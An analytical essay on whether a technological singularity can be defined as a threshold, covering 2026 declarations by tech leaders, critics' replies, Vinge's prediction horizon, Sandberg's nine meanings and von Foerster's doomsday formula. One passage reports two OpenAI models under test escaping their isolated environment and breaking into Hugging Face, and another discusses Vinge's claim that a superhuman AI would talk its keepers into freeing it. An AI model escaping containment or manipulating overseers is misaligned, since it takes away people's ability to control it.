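# Can a technological singularity be defined as a threshold without predicting what will happen?

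## What people mean by a singularity threshold

A technological singularity is a supposed turning point at which technological change, usually caused by artificial intelligence (AI), becomes so rapid or so different in kind that life afterwards no longer resembles life before. The mathematician John von Neumann used the word in this context in the 1950s. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil later popularized it. Writers have never agreed on one meaning. Some use it for the arrival of machines that outdo people at every intellectual task, others for a loop in which AI builds better AI, and others for the point at which forecasts stop working.

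Each of these uses involves a threshold, a stated boundary in some quantity or form of organisation, with one kind of behaviour on each side. For example, at normal pressure water stays liquid below 100 °C and turns to vapour above it. Anyone can define that boundary without predicting that a particular kettle will reach it. People who talk about the singularity tend to suppose a boundary, announce that the world has crossed it or soon will, and describe life beyond it, without separating these steps. A threshold claim is a statement that a given threshold exists, that something has crossed it, or that something will cross it. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

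### The declarations of 2026

In 2026 several leaders of technology companies said that the singularity had begun. In January Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, said "We have entered the technological singularity" on a podcast with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis. According to LaPresse (2026), he compared it to an event horizon, the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns. The comparison suggests irreversibility as a criterion, but Musk named nothing that people could have reversed in 2025 and could no longer reverse in 2026. Within weeks he made a weaker claim. Reacting to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, he wrote of "just the very early stages of the singularity" and added that humanity uses much less than a billionth of the Sun's power (Fortune, 2026). By late July the criterion was skill. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026)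 quotes the claim that AI was "already superhuman at many things". Calculators and chess programs have been superhuman at some things for decades, so this criterion depends on how many things count as many. Electrek (2026) sets these statements beside Musk's earlier forecasts, including a 2024 prediction that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as able as a person at all kinds of tasks, would arrive by 2025. That record is a reason to distrust Musk's dates, but it has less bearing on whether anyone could define the threshold.

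Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, then said on 25 July, "We are now, like, in the singularity", but gave no criterion. Reporters supplied their own criteria. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (Zahn, 2026) defined the threshold as technology that can improve itself, while *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) defined it as AI that surpasses humans. A program could meet either condition without meeting the other.

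Altman's position has also changed. In June 2025, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity was already past the event horizon, though Fortune (2025) read the title as a sign that Altman expected a fairly slow transition. In December 2026, five months after the July remark, Altman said that "we are on the eve of the singularity", according to *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026). The June 2025 and December 2026 statements are compatible, since a traveller falling into a black hole crosses the event horizon before reaching the singularity. The July statement contradicts the December one unless the word changed its meaning in between. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) notes that the singularity has "no agreed measurable threshold and no set date", so no measurement can settle which of the two was wrong.

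In a letter to investors of 19 August, the leaders of the payments company Stripe (2026) wrote that "we decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity". The signatories, founders Patrick and John Collison and their colleague Will Gaybrick, called the term fuzzy and distanced themselves from millenarian forecasts. Their criterion was "a large inflection in long-run trends", and their example was a jump in the rate at which people create new firms. Primack and Lawler (2026), who first reported the letter in *Stripe says "the singularity" has begun*, interpreted it the same way. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, gives a stronger version of the sentence, in which the world "had entered the singularity" on that day, but Stripe wrote that it "decided" on the date, which makes it a working assumption.

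Stripe's evidence is more concrete than anything the other speakers offered. The company told Kahn that incorporations through Atlas, its service for forming Delaware corporations, had more than doubled since January. New sign-ups rose 50% year over year, the biggest jump ever, and the median new customer in 2026 was earning 50% more than the median 2025 customer had at the same stage. According to the letter, Stripe's own net revenue grew 41% in the first half of the year. *The silicon god delusion*, a commentary on the letter, objects to "wooly notions stated with axiomatic certainty". That criticism fits the letter's use of the word "singularity" but not the figures.

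The figures all come from one company's customers, and they come without a standard for how large an inflection must be. The signatories themselves mention a selection effect, since innovative businesses are more likely to choose Stripe. The doubling on Atlas is also much larger than the national change. An analysis of Census Bureau data by the Nasdaq Economic Institute, which Kahn cites, found 20% more one-person firms since 2025 and roughly flat formation of firms with several people. Growth was also fast before the supposed starting date. Payment volume on Stripe rose 34% in 2025, according to Primack and Lawler. Comparing that with the 41% figure doesn't show an acceleration, because the first measures payment volume and the second measures revenue.

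Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, stated the clearest criterion. He told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok on 17 October that the singularity is the point at which AI speeds up science and technology so much that humans find it hard to keep up. Clark (2026) said in *Import AI 477* that the year had brought "convincing evidence that it has now begun". He cited AI solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, viruses that researchers designed from scratch with AI, AI systems that operate laboratory equipment, and a nearly tenfold rise in the code that Anthropic's researchers produce. His baseline was half a century in which research productivity fell while the number of researchers grew.

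The baseline is a rate, though, and most of the evidence is a list of achievements showing that AI can work at the frontier of science. These achievements do not measure whether science as a whole has sped up, which Clark expected to happen in "the coming years". The best support for the criterion comes from a single field, mathematics, where people were struggling to keep up. Kahn reports that after OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers in October, some mathematicians expected to need months or even years to understand the proofs.

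Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, used a more cautious image. "We're at the foothills of the singularity," he said as he closed Google's developer conference in May. Foothills come before the mountain, so he was not claiming that we had crossed a threshold. Hours later, however, he told the reporter Reed Albergotti that the singularity "means the era that we're in", which would mean that we have already crossed it. Albergotti (2026) also reports, in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, that Google had debated the foothills line beforehand. At Stanford in June, Hassabis said that people would look back in ten years and realise that they had been standing in the foothills (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). It may be right that we can recognise the foothills only in hindsight, but then we have nothing to check in the meantime.

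### Replies to the declarations

Soon after Altman's July podcast, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that none of the speakers had defined what they meant. He argued that the singularity had not arrived under the definitions in circulation. The age of abundance that Musk and Diamandis promise has not come. Technology has not grown beyond human control, since people can still switch it off. Humans have not merged with AI through brain implants, and the future has not become impossible to foresee. No machine surpasses people in every area, as I. J. Good's 1965 account of an intelligence explosion requires. To test this last definition, Marcus used ten tasks from an earlier bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage and found that AI could do at most two.

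The complaint about definitions fits Altman better than it fits Stripe or Clark, who both stated a criterion. The tests differ in quality. Enthusiasts expect abundance to result from a singularity, so its absence tells us little about whether the world has crossed a boundary. A working off switch is evidence about control, but science could advance beyond human understanding while every off switch still worked. Marcus gives hardly any argument for his opinion on foreseeability. The ten tasks are the best test because anyone can repeat the count. Marcus made his count before OpenAI's October release, so a new one might produce a different result.

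Much of the July argument was about one incident, in which two OpenAI models under test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Marcus answered that a human had launched the exercise with the usual safeguards off. Brian Jackson, a research director at the advisory firm Info-Tech, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that escape was only part of a singularity. He said the AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself, and "that didn't happen at all".

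In *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter (2026) of the University of Sydney apply two conditions for a singularity, that a system repeatedly improves itself and that it exceeds human intelligence. They argue that neither is met. A language model's parameters stay fixed once training ends, so the model that broke into Hugging Face was unchanged afterwards. They also don't think people and machines can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. AI far outdoes people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do.

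Riemer and Peter agree with Clark on most of the facts about self-improvement, although their argument seems to contradict his statement to the IMF that AI now contributes to its own development. They grant that models generate training data and write code for the software around them, and Axios notes that humans still choose research goals, check results and run the computing infrastructure. The two sides disagree about which system is under discussion. A single trained model does not improve itself, but a laboratory made up of people, models and computers does, and the models' share of that work can grow. Their argument against ranking intelligence on a single ladder is harder to answer. If intelligence has no common scale, "exceeds human intelligence" marks no boundary until someone replaces it with a list of tasks or some other quantity.

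### Von Neumann and Kurzweil

The idea has been vague from the start. In a 1958 tribute to von Neumann, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology was advancing ever faster and seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam did not mention machine intelligence or a date, and the only quantity he referred to was the speed of change. He also said only that progress appeared to be approaching a singularity.

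In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted that AI would reach human level around 2029 and that by 2045 people would "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with the intelligence they had created (quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace*, 2025). The billionfold figure has no unit, since nobody has said what a person with twice the effective intelligence of another could do, let alone a billion times. The date adds another difficulty because it could be part of the definition or a forecast about a threshold defined separately. If the merger came in 2060, Kurzweil's singularity would never have happened on the first reading and would have come late on the second.

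Writers disagree about where the metaphor comes from. *Machines of Loving Grace* traces the name to the point where a mathematical function breaks down, usually because it tends to infinity. The computer scientist Amnon Eden traces it to black holes, at whose centre density and the curvature of space-time lose their meaning. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) treats the surrounding horizon, which nobody outside can see past, as the helpful part of the metaphor. A reader who has the mathematical meaning in mind may dismiss the whole subject because nothing physical becomes infinite, but that objection does not apply to most of what people have meant by the word.

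### Nine meanings

Anders Sandberg gives the most useful list of meanings of "singularity" in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. He found nine in the literature and remarked that many writers, including Vinge, mix several of them.

| Meaning | What the word then refers to | A proponent |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and economy and society change with it | Ray Kurzweil |
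| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of still better technology | Gary Flake |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | I. J. Good |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Technology creates an intelligence greater than the human one | The Singularity Institute |
| Prediction horizon | Present knowledge no longer allows anyone to predict the future | Vernor Vinge |
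| Phase transition | The world shifts to a new form of organisation | Valentin Turchin |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis changes the dynamics | Didier Sornette |
| Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-shaped curve and passes from speeding up to slowing down | Theodore Modis |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some domain reaches infinity at a finite time | Few if any; perhaps Frank Tipler |

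Several of these can be true together. An intelligence explosion is a special case of self-improving technology, and if it runs far enough it produces superintelligence. But superintelligence does not require an intelligence explosion. In the simplest model that Sandberg discusses, human intelligence stays at a constant level *X* while machine intelligence grows along a straight line, *Y* = *a* + *bt*. Machines reach the human level at time *t* = (*X* − *a*)/*b*, without acceleration or feedback. People might still experience this as a sudden leap, because they notice differences near their own level much more readily than differences far below it.

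Accelerating change and the inflexion point are different parts of an S-curve. Sandberg writes this curve as *X*′ = *r*(*K* − *X*)*X*, where *X* is the amount of knowledge, *X*′ its rate of growth, *r* a constant and *K* the most that anyone could ever know. While *X* is small compared with *K*, the rate is close to *rKX* and growth looks exponential. The rate peaks when *X* reaches half of *K*, then falls towards zero. So a singularity in the sense of an inflexion point is when growth stops accelerating. Stripe's "inflection in long-run trends" is a bend upwards, which is almost the opposite.

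Other pairs of definitions exclude each other. A quantity that levels off below a ceiling cannot grow without limit, so the inflexion point and infinite progress cannot both describe the same quantity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, pointed out in 2007 that the prediction horizon conflicts with Kurzweil's version of accelerating change, which extends trend lines past the arrival of superhuman intelligence to predict what will happen afterwards. If those trend lines are reliable, the horizon does not lie at the arrival of superhuman intelligence, where Vinge put it.

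Whether something counts as a singularity can also depend on its scale and speed. Sandberg distinguishes a local singularity, in which one system or small group takes off, from a global one that involves the whole economy, and a fast singularity from a slow one. An intelligence explosion could therefore happen inside one laboratory while the world economy grew at an ordinary rate. Someone could also consistently accept a slow singularity and deny a runaway one. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes a commentator, Szczerba, who allows that a gentler singularity may be under way but finds "no evidence that machines have entered a runaway cycle".

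Eden thinks that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of the century, despite their variety, combine acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. This standard is much stricter than Sandberg's list because a claim must meet all three conditions. Stripe's claim covers acceleration and perhaps discontinuity but does not include superintelligence. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whom Eden counts as a critic, accepts acceleration and superintelligence but denies that the step would be any sharper than earlier ones in cosmic history. Even Eden's standard leaves two scenarios open, superintelligent machines and technologically enhanced humans, which would require quite different measurements.

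### What "predicting outcomes" can mean

A person who defines a singularity may be making up to three predictions: that the world will cross the threshold, when it will cross, and what will follow. Kurzweil made all three. Stripe's leaders asserted a crossing and gave its exact date, but wrote that nobody can know specifically how AI will reshape the world. In December Altman called the trend towards new inventions "certain" but their order "very unpredictable", and declined to make a confident prediction about 2029, which commits Altman to very little beyond the direction of change.

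The distinction matters because each prediction can fail on its own. A predicted date can pass without making the threshold any less well defined, and a crossing can happen without the predicted consequences. Confusion arises when a prediction becomes part of the definition. If "singularity" means an irreversible leap into abundance, as in Musk's January account, then nobody can establish that it has begun until the abundance has arrived and lasted. The prediction horizon is an awkward case because that definition does refer to what comes afterwards, but only as something nobody can foresee.

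### What a definition has to state

A definition that avoids these troubles has to state five things.

1. The quantity. "Intelligence" will not do without a scale or a list of tasks. "The pace of science" needs a measure too, and a count of papers, of solved problems or of useful inventions might each give a different answer.
2. The boundary value. "Smarter than people" looks like one, but people may change. Altman expects them to, and for that reason described a limit on AI relative to human intelligence as something that need not last forever. The definition must say whether the yardstick is people as they are now or people as they will be.
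3. The period over which the value must hold. Marcus describes employers that boasted of cutting staff thanks to AI and then quietly rehired. A threshold in employment would have seemed crossed on the day of the layoffs and uncrossed a year later.
4. The population or system covered, such as one model, one laboratory, the customers of one company, a country or the world.
5. What would count as not crossed. Quiroz-Gutierrez observes that under Altman's gradual version every new capability could pass for another sign that the transformation has arrived. If no result could count against a claim, the results that seem to support it carry no weight.

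Suppose someone uses Stripe's criterion to define a threshold as a rate of new incorporations at least twice that of 2025 for four quarters in a row, with any lower quarter counting as a failure. If the system is Atlas, the doubling that Stripe reported meets the required rate and only has to last for the required period. If the system is all new firms in the United States, a 20% rise among one-person firms and no rise among the rest fall far short. The two definitions differ only in the system they measure, but they give opposite answers on the same evidence. Neither needs a forecast, but they also don't explain why a doubling should be called a singularity, and a change in tax law could cause one too.

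## A threshold where prediction fails

Vernor Vinge defined the singularity by what people would no longer be able to foresee. In a 1983 *Omni* column, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that "the world will pass far beyond our understanding". He thought science-fiction writers already felt the effect, because to set an intelligible story more than a century ahead they had to put a nuclear war in between to hold progress back.

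Ten years later, Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, turned the idea into an argument. Computers, networks, brain–computer interfaces or biology would produce minds superior to ours, and he called their arrival "a point where our models must be discarded". The argument runs as follows:

1. Minds more intelligent than humans will drive events.
2. Humans cannot model what more intelligent minds will do.
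3. Therefore human models of events fail once such minds arrive.

Vinge's singularity has a cause, the arrival of superhuman minds, and an effect, the failure of our models. Either could happen without the other. Vinge treated the cause as essential. In a 2001 interview excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he said that von Neumann had also expected an unknowable future, but because of very advanced technology rather than something smarter than people. If superhuman minds arrived and forecasts still worked, it would be unclear from Vinge's wording whether a singularity had occurred. If we treat the failure of our models as a threshold in its own right, it is a prediction horizon, the point beyond which a given observer's methods no longer produce useful forecasts.

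### Minds that drive events

Vinge backed the first premise with a forecast, writing that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He added that the forecast might fail if single neurons compute far more than most researchers supposed. In that case, the computers of 1992 could have been ten orders of magnitude weaker than a brain, and hardware progress would level off before any machine became intelligent. He thought that competition would make the event unavoidable if it was possible. The singularity can be defined without these predictions, because the definition can be conditional on superhuman intelligence arriving.

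However, superior intelligence does not by itself give a machine control over events. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov at chess, had no control over events outside the game. A machine could surpass people at everything and still only answer the questions they chose to ask. Vinge replied that nobody could confine such a machine for long, because if its keepers thought a million times more slowly than it did, it would talk them into setting it free.

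That reply predicts what a superhuman mind would achieve, so Vinge's defence of the first premise conflicts with the second. He could avoid the conflict by using his own distinction between "weakly" and "strongly" superhuman minds. A weakly superhuman mind is a human-like mind that runs faster, and perhaps we can predict what it would do by imagining ourselves in its place. A strongly superhuman mind would differ in kind. Vinge illustrated the difference with a dog's mind, which he doubted would ever reach a human insight, even if it ran at high speed for a thousand years of dog time. But then the argument for unpredictability applies only to strongly superhuman minds, and Vinge admitted that it is hard to say what those would be like.

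### Unpredictable moves and predictable results

In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky described the strongest form of the second premise: to know where Deep Blue would move, you would have to play chess at Deep Blue's level, so the future after smarter-than-human intelligence is "absolutely unpredictable". The claim about chess moves is right, because anyone who could predict every move could play those moves and be as strong as the program. But it does not follow that the future is absolutely unpredictable.

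Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* shows why with a thought experiment. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, you write down how likely you think each legal move is. If there are 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will play, you can give each one 5%. Now suppose a second program picks its moves at random according to your percentages. In any position, your forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat the random program. If Deep Blue makes a move that surprises you, it is probably better than anything you had found, whereas a surprising move from the random program is probably a blunder. So you know something about the result that your move-by-move probabilities do not contain.

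In *Belief in Intelligence*, from Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict a single turn, but you can confidently predict that you will arrive, even without knowing where in the city the drive begins. You only need to know that your friend wants to get you there and can find the way.

Those two conditions limit what we can conclude from the chess example. The rules of chess fix the goal, but people might not know a superhuman machine's goals. They could then predict that it would succeed, but not what outcome it would bring about. Arbital offers a partial answer with an example in which means are easier to predict than ends. If we found a well-designed alien machine, we could recognise its superconducting cables as an efficient way to carry power without knowing what the power was for.

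Predicting who will win a chess game also depends on one player being much stronger. If two equally strong programs play each other, a human spectator can't predict the moves or the winner. A world where many superhuman systems pursue conflicting goals might be more like that match than like Deep Blue against an amateur. The second premise is false in general, but it could hold in such a world.

Vinge seems to have accepted a weaker version. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, a message to a mailing list, reported that Vinge had mostly satisfied him that "unknowable" was not meant literally, and that the refined phrase was "qualitatively less understandable". Hanson found this hard to object to and thought the remaining dispute was about timing. Most people would grant that our descendants might become very hard to imagine over the next billion years, while Vinge expected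 this to take a few years once superhuman AI appeared. The weaker version is more plausible, but it makes a poor threshold because understanding can decline by degrees, and Vinge did not say how much decline would count.

### Why the horizon moves

Physics has prediction horizons that we can calculate. AI Impacts' *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* considers an idealised table on which a ball bounces between three round disks without friction. Any error in the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce. According to AI Impacts, a research group, an error the size of an atom grows as large as the disks after 12 bounces, and from then on nobody can say where the ball will be. If *ε* is the initial error and *E* the largest error we can accept, the forecast lasts for

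*n* = log(*E*/*ε*) / log 5

bounces. With the same disks, someone who measures the ball's position to a thousandth of a millimetre can forecast about six bounces. Someone who measures to the nearest millimetre can forecast about two.

The horizon therefore depends on the observer's instruments, the accuracy we require, and the question we ask. AI Impacts notes that the statistics of a chaotic motion often remain predictable when its exact path does not. Even a superhuman mind would have prediction horizons, since a millionfold improvement in measurement extends the prediction by fewer than nine bounces.

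Forecasts about society vary in the same way. A demographer can say fairly accurately how many 40-year-olds a country will have in ten years, but nobody can name the most popular song of that year. Prediction has many horizons, not a single date on which the future becomes unpredictable. Most of these horizons move forward as time passes, just as a weather forecast always reaches about the same number of days ahead.

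In an earlier message, Hanson (1998) pointed out that prediction gets harder as the gap between the forecast and the event grows, whatever the two dates are. Vinge's claim that a special date makes prediction harder is much stronger. It is also testable, at least in hindsight. The test would compare many forecasts that all look five years ahead, some reaching across the supposed date and others ending before it. If the date is special, the forecasts that cross it should do clearly worse than the others. If both groups do equally well, the date made prediction no harder than usual.

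### The black-hole comparison

In 1983 Vinge compared the singularity to the centre of a black hole, where, according to Stephen Hawking (quoted by the Long Now Foundation), "our ability to predict the future would break down". Yudkowsky, Musk and Altman have compared it to the event horizon instead.

The event horizon is a good image for a one-way boundary but a misleading one for a visible turning point. According to general relativity, someone who falls through the horizon of a very large black hole notices nothing special there, because the tidal forces that would stretch their body are weak at the horizon and become dangerous only further in. If a technological threshold worked the same way, people would cross it without being able to tell from any experience that they had.

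A second difficulty, which matters more for a definition, is that physicists define the event horizon by whether light from a given place can ever escape. That depends on everything that happens later, including whether more matter falls in, so nobody can locate the horizon exactly from present measurements. Anyone who says that we have passed a technological event horizon in this sense is therefore predicting that there will never be a way back.

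The comparison also misplaces humanity, because observers who stay outside a black hole never see what happens inside, while people who live through a technological upheaval find out what comes next. An ordinary horizon, which recedes as one walks towards it, fits their situation better. Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, a reply in the same exchange, conceded that a person who became more than human would see a horizon of this kind. He kept the word "singularity" because he expected a change as large as the step from chimpanzee to human, and he was not sure that the person would still be the same person afterwards. He wrote that a child contains the embryo it grew from, but he thought "horizon" was the wrong word for a change that large.

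### Popper's argument and Maxwell's singular points

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a reason to think that nobody could ever predict history, with or without superhuman minds. He was arguing against historicism, the belief that history follows laws that let us foretell its next stage. *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out the argument from his 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. We cannot predict the course of history because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it, and we cannot predict that growth by rational or scientific methods. Anyone who knew today what people will discover tomorrow would already have made the discovery. Popper admitted that this brief argument was not a logical proof, but he claimed to have proved elsewhere that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's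 *Karl Popper* explains, he concluded from this that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge.

Popper's argument is convincing about the content of discoveries but weaker about everything else. A physicist can predict that a better instrument will add a decimal place to a measured value without knowing what the digit will be. Popper himself allowed predictions that certain developments will occur under certain conditions, and ruled out historical predictions only to the extent that new knowledge affects the outcome.

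Even if the argument is sound, it doesn't identify a special threshold. It applied in 1450 as much as it does now, and it would apply to a civilisation of superhuman machines. At most, it suggests that people can forecast less far ahead when discovery speeds up. If they can forecast only across about ten years' worth of discoveries at the current pace, and discovery becomes ten times as fast, they can forecast only about one year ahead. Vinge thought he had noticed something similar. When he began writing, radical ideas took decades to spread through the culture, and by 1993 they seemed to take about eighteen months, though he added that he might just be losing his imagination with age.

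In his 1873 essay *Determinism and Free Will*, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell traced another kind of unpredictability to situations in which a tiny cause decides between very different outcomes. His examples include a rock loosened by frost and balanced on a "singular point" of a mountainside, a spark that sets a forest alight, and a word that starts a war. Unlike Popper's argument, Maxwell's identifies particular places and moments where prediction fails.

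The rock's singular point is a position from which a push too small to measure could send it down either side of the ridge. We can define that point without predicting whether any rock will ever rest there or which way it would fall. An observer of the rock at least knows both valleys, though not which one it will reach, whereas Vinge thought that we could not even list the possibilities. A singular point also does not require a superior mind, and history could contain many of them. An AI laboratory's decision might be one, and so might a close vote in a parliament.

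### Three schools and their pictures of the future

Yudkowsky's essay sorted the discussion of the singularity into three schools, each with a moderate core claim and a strong one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, so we can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive |
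| Event horizon | Minds that surpass ours will make the future different in kind | Nobody can predict anything about that future |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds will use their intelligence to make themselves smarter still | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence rapidly surges far past the human level |

Although the core claims support each other, the strong claims tend to conflict. A forecast that extends today's trend in computing power to 2099 conflicts with the prediction horizon. It also contradicts the strong intelligence-explosion claim, which implies that progress would outpace that trend. And anyone who describes a rapid climb to superintelligence has predicted something about a future that is supposed to be unpredictable.

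Vinge had the same problem. He wrote that he had only analogies for what would happen a month or two after the singularity, but in the same essay he predicted that the change would probably come faster than any earlier technical revolution. He also predicted that superhuman minds would communicate at very high bandwidth, copy and merge pieces of themselves, and expand or shrink their self-awareness to suit the problem. Either these descriptions are reliable, and some of what follows the singularity can be predicted, or they are guesses that readers should give little weight. A consistent version of his view is that some broad features of that world are foreseeable but most details are not, which is also true of our own next fifty years.

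Yudkowsky also criticised definitions that come without an argument. He asked, for example, what made the inflexion point interesting apart from its definition. The same question applies to a prediction horizon. We can define one without claiming that superhuman minds will cause it, but then we need a separate reason to think crossing it matters.

### Measuring the horizon

We can measure a prediction horizon using forecast records. Suppose that every quarter a group of forecasters gives probabilities for 200 yes-or-no questions about technology, each with a definite answer one year later. For each question, *p* is the forecast probability of "yes", and *o* is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The Brier score *B*, a standard measure of accuracy, is the average of (*p* − *o*)². Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25, so we can define skill as 1 − *B*/0.25. Perfect forecasts then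 have a skill of 1, and always saying 50% gives a skill of 0.

If events that forecasters call 80% likely happen eight times in ten, the average score is 0.16 and the skill is 0.36. If those events happen only half the time, the score rises to 0.34 and the skill falls to −0.36. We could say that the horizon has moved closer than one year if skill stays at or below zero for four quarters in a row. This definition does not assume that the crossing will ever happen or predict what would follow. Its main drawback is delay, since forecasts from the last of the four quarters cannot be scored until a year after they are made.

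Low skill alone does not show that forecasters have reached a horizon. If they keep expecting progress to be slower than it is, they can correct the error by raising their probabilities. They have reached a horizon only if no such correction helps, for example because the events they call 80% likely and the events they call 20% likely both happen half the time. Measured skill can also fall because organisers drop questions that have become easy, even if the world is as predictable as before. A war or an epidemic could also ruin a year's forecasts. The same forecasters should therefore answer a second set of questions about matters AI hardly affects. If skill collapses only on the first set, AI is a more likely cause.

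People have been bad at predicting when AI will arrive for decades. *How We're Predicting AI*, a study of past forecasts, found evidence for the old joke that AI is always 15 to 25 years away. No group of forecasters stood out, including experts. A person who said "in twenty years" in 1960 and one who said it in 1990 cannot both have been right, so such forecasts tell us little about the date. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive in the twentieth century, and Musk predicted in 2024 that AGI would arrive in 2025. Since these forecasts were already poor long before any system came close to human ability, another missed date is not evidence that a singularity has begun.

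Questions with fixed tasks, like those in Marcus's bet with Brundage, are more useful. But ten tasks are far too few to show whether forecasting skill is falling, and a single bet cannot show how skill changes from year to year.

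## A threshold where a growth curve runs to infinity

A finite-time singularity is a date at which a quantity in a mathematical model becomes infinite. Anyone can calculate such a date from past data, so it looks far more precise than a prediction horizon. In the best-known example, world population becomes infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

### The doomsday formula

Populations of fruit flies in milk bottles grow until crowding stops them. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, suggested that people are different because they communicate and cooperate. A larger human population might protect its members better, so that growth per head would rise with numbers. If growth per head is proportional to *N*^(1/*k*), where *N* is the population and *k* a constant close to 1, the population follows a hyperbola:

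*N* = *K*/(*t*₀ − *t*)^*k*

Here *t* is the year, *K* is another constant, and *t*₀ is the date at which the curve reaches infinity. The three researchers, who worked at the University of Illinois, fitted this curve to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. They obtained

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

with a typical error of about 7%. The decimal .87 falls on 13 November, which was von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, since the paper gives *t*₀ a margin of five and a half years either way.

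The table compares the formula's value at the start of each year with the real population. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) gives the years in which the population reached three, four and five billion. The latest figure comes from *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026).

| Year | Formula (billions) | Real population (billions) |
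|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

For three decades the world had more people than the formula predicted. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published a piece in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to the historian Alan MacEachern, the formula began to lose accuracy only around 1993. The curve overtook the real population at about that time.

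The departure appears earlier in growth rates. The formula implies growth of 0.99/(2026.87 − *t*) a year, which was 1.5% in 1960 and keeps rising. Real growth peaked at 2.1% in 1970, according to Johansen and Sornette, and the formula's rate has been above that peak since about 1980.

This explains much of the disagreement about when the data departed from the curve. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) says the departure began in the 1960s, and *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by a general nonlinear dynamical model* (2025) places a change of growth regime around 1970. *End of the world in 2026?*, which compares population totals, puts the departure around 2000. *Hominid evolution* (2010) still found no clear deviation, but it used a later singular date, which postpones the steep part of the curve. The 1960 formula gives 10.9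 billion people for 2010, when there were about 7 billion.

Allowing for the margin of error does not make the formula accurate either. If we move *t*₀ to the end of its range, mid-2032, and keep the other constants the same, the formula still gives almost 15 billion people for 2020.

### The defence of 1962

The paper drew several letters of criticism. The three researchers replied in *Science* in April 1962 with "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies", which Umpleby lists in *Papers on World Population*. Demographers commonly distinguish a projection, which is a calculation of what would follow if certain assumptions held, from a forecast, which is a claim about what will happen. If the doomsday date was a projection, the events of November 2026 cannot refute it.

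The distinction fits the paper's subtitle, in which the population becomes infinite only "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". It also fits the paper's purpose. Von Foerster and his colleagues wanted society to build a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would reduce the average family to slightly more than two children. When the paper came out, Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported that von Foerster "does not really believe" in the infinity. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, recalls discussing the paper with him and describes it as a tongue-in-cheek way of urging people to act before the planet's limits curbed growth for them.

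But the paper also contains forecasts. Von Foerster and colleagues wrote that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years" and concluded "with considerable confidence" that technology would keep feeding people for at least three more generations. They claimed that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The defence does not cover these statements, because they concern how well the curve predicts the world. It works for the formula, but it makes the date uninformative until someone says how long past growth will continue.

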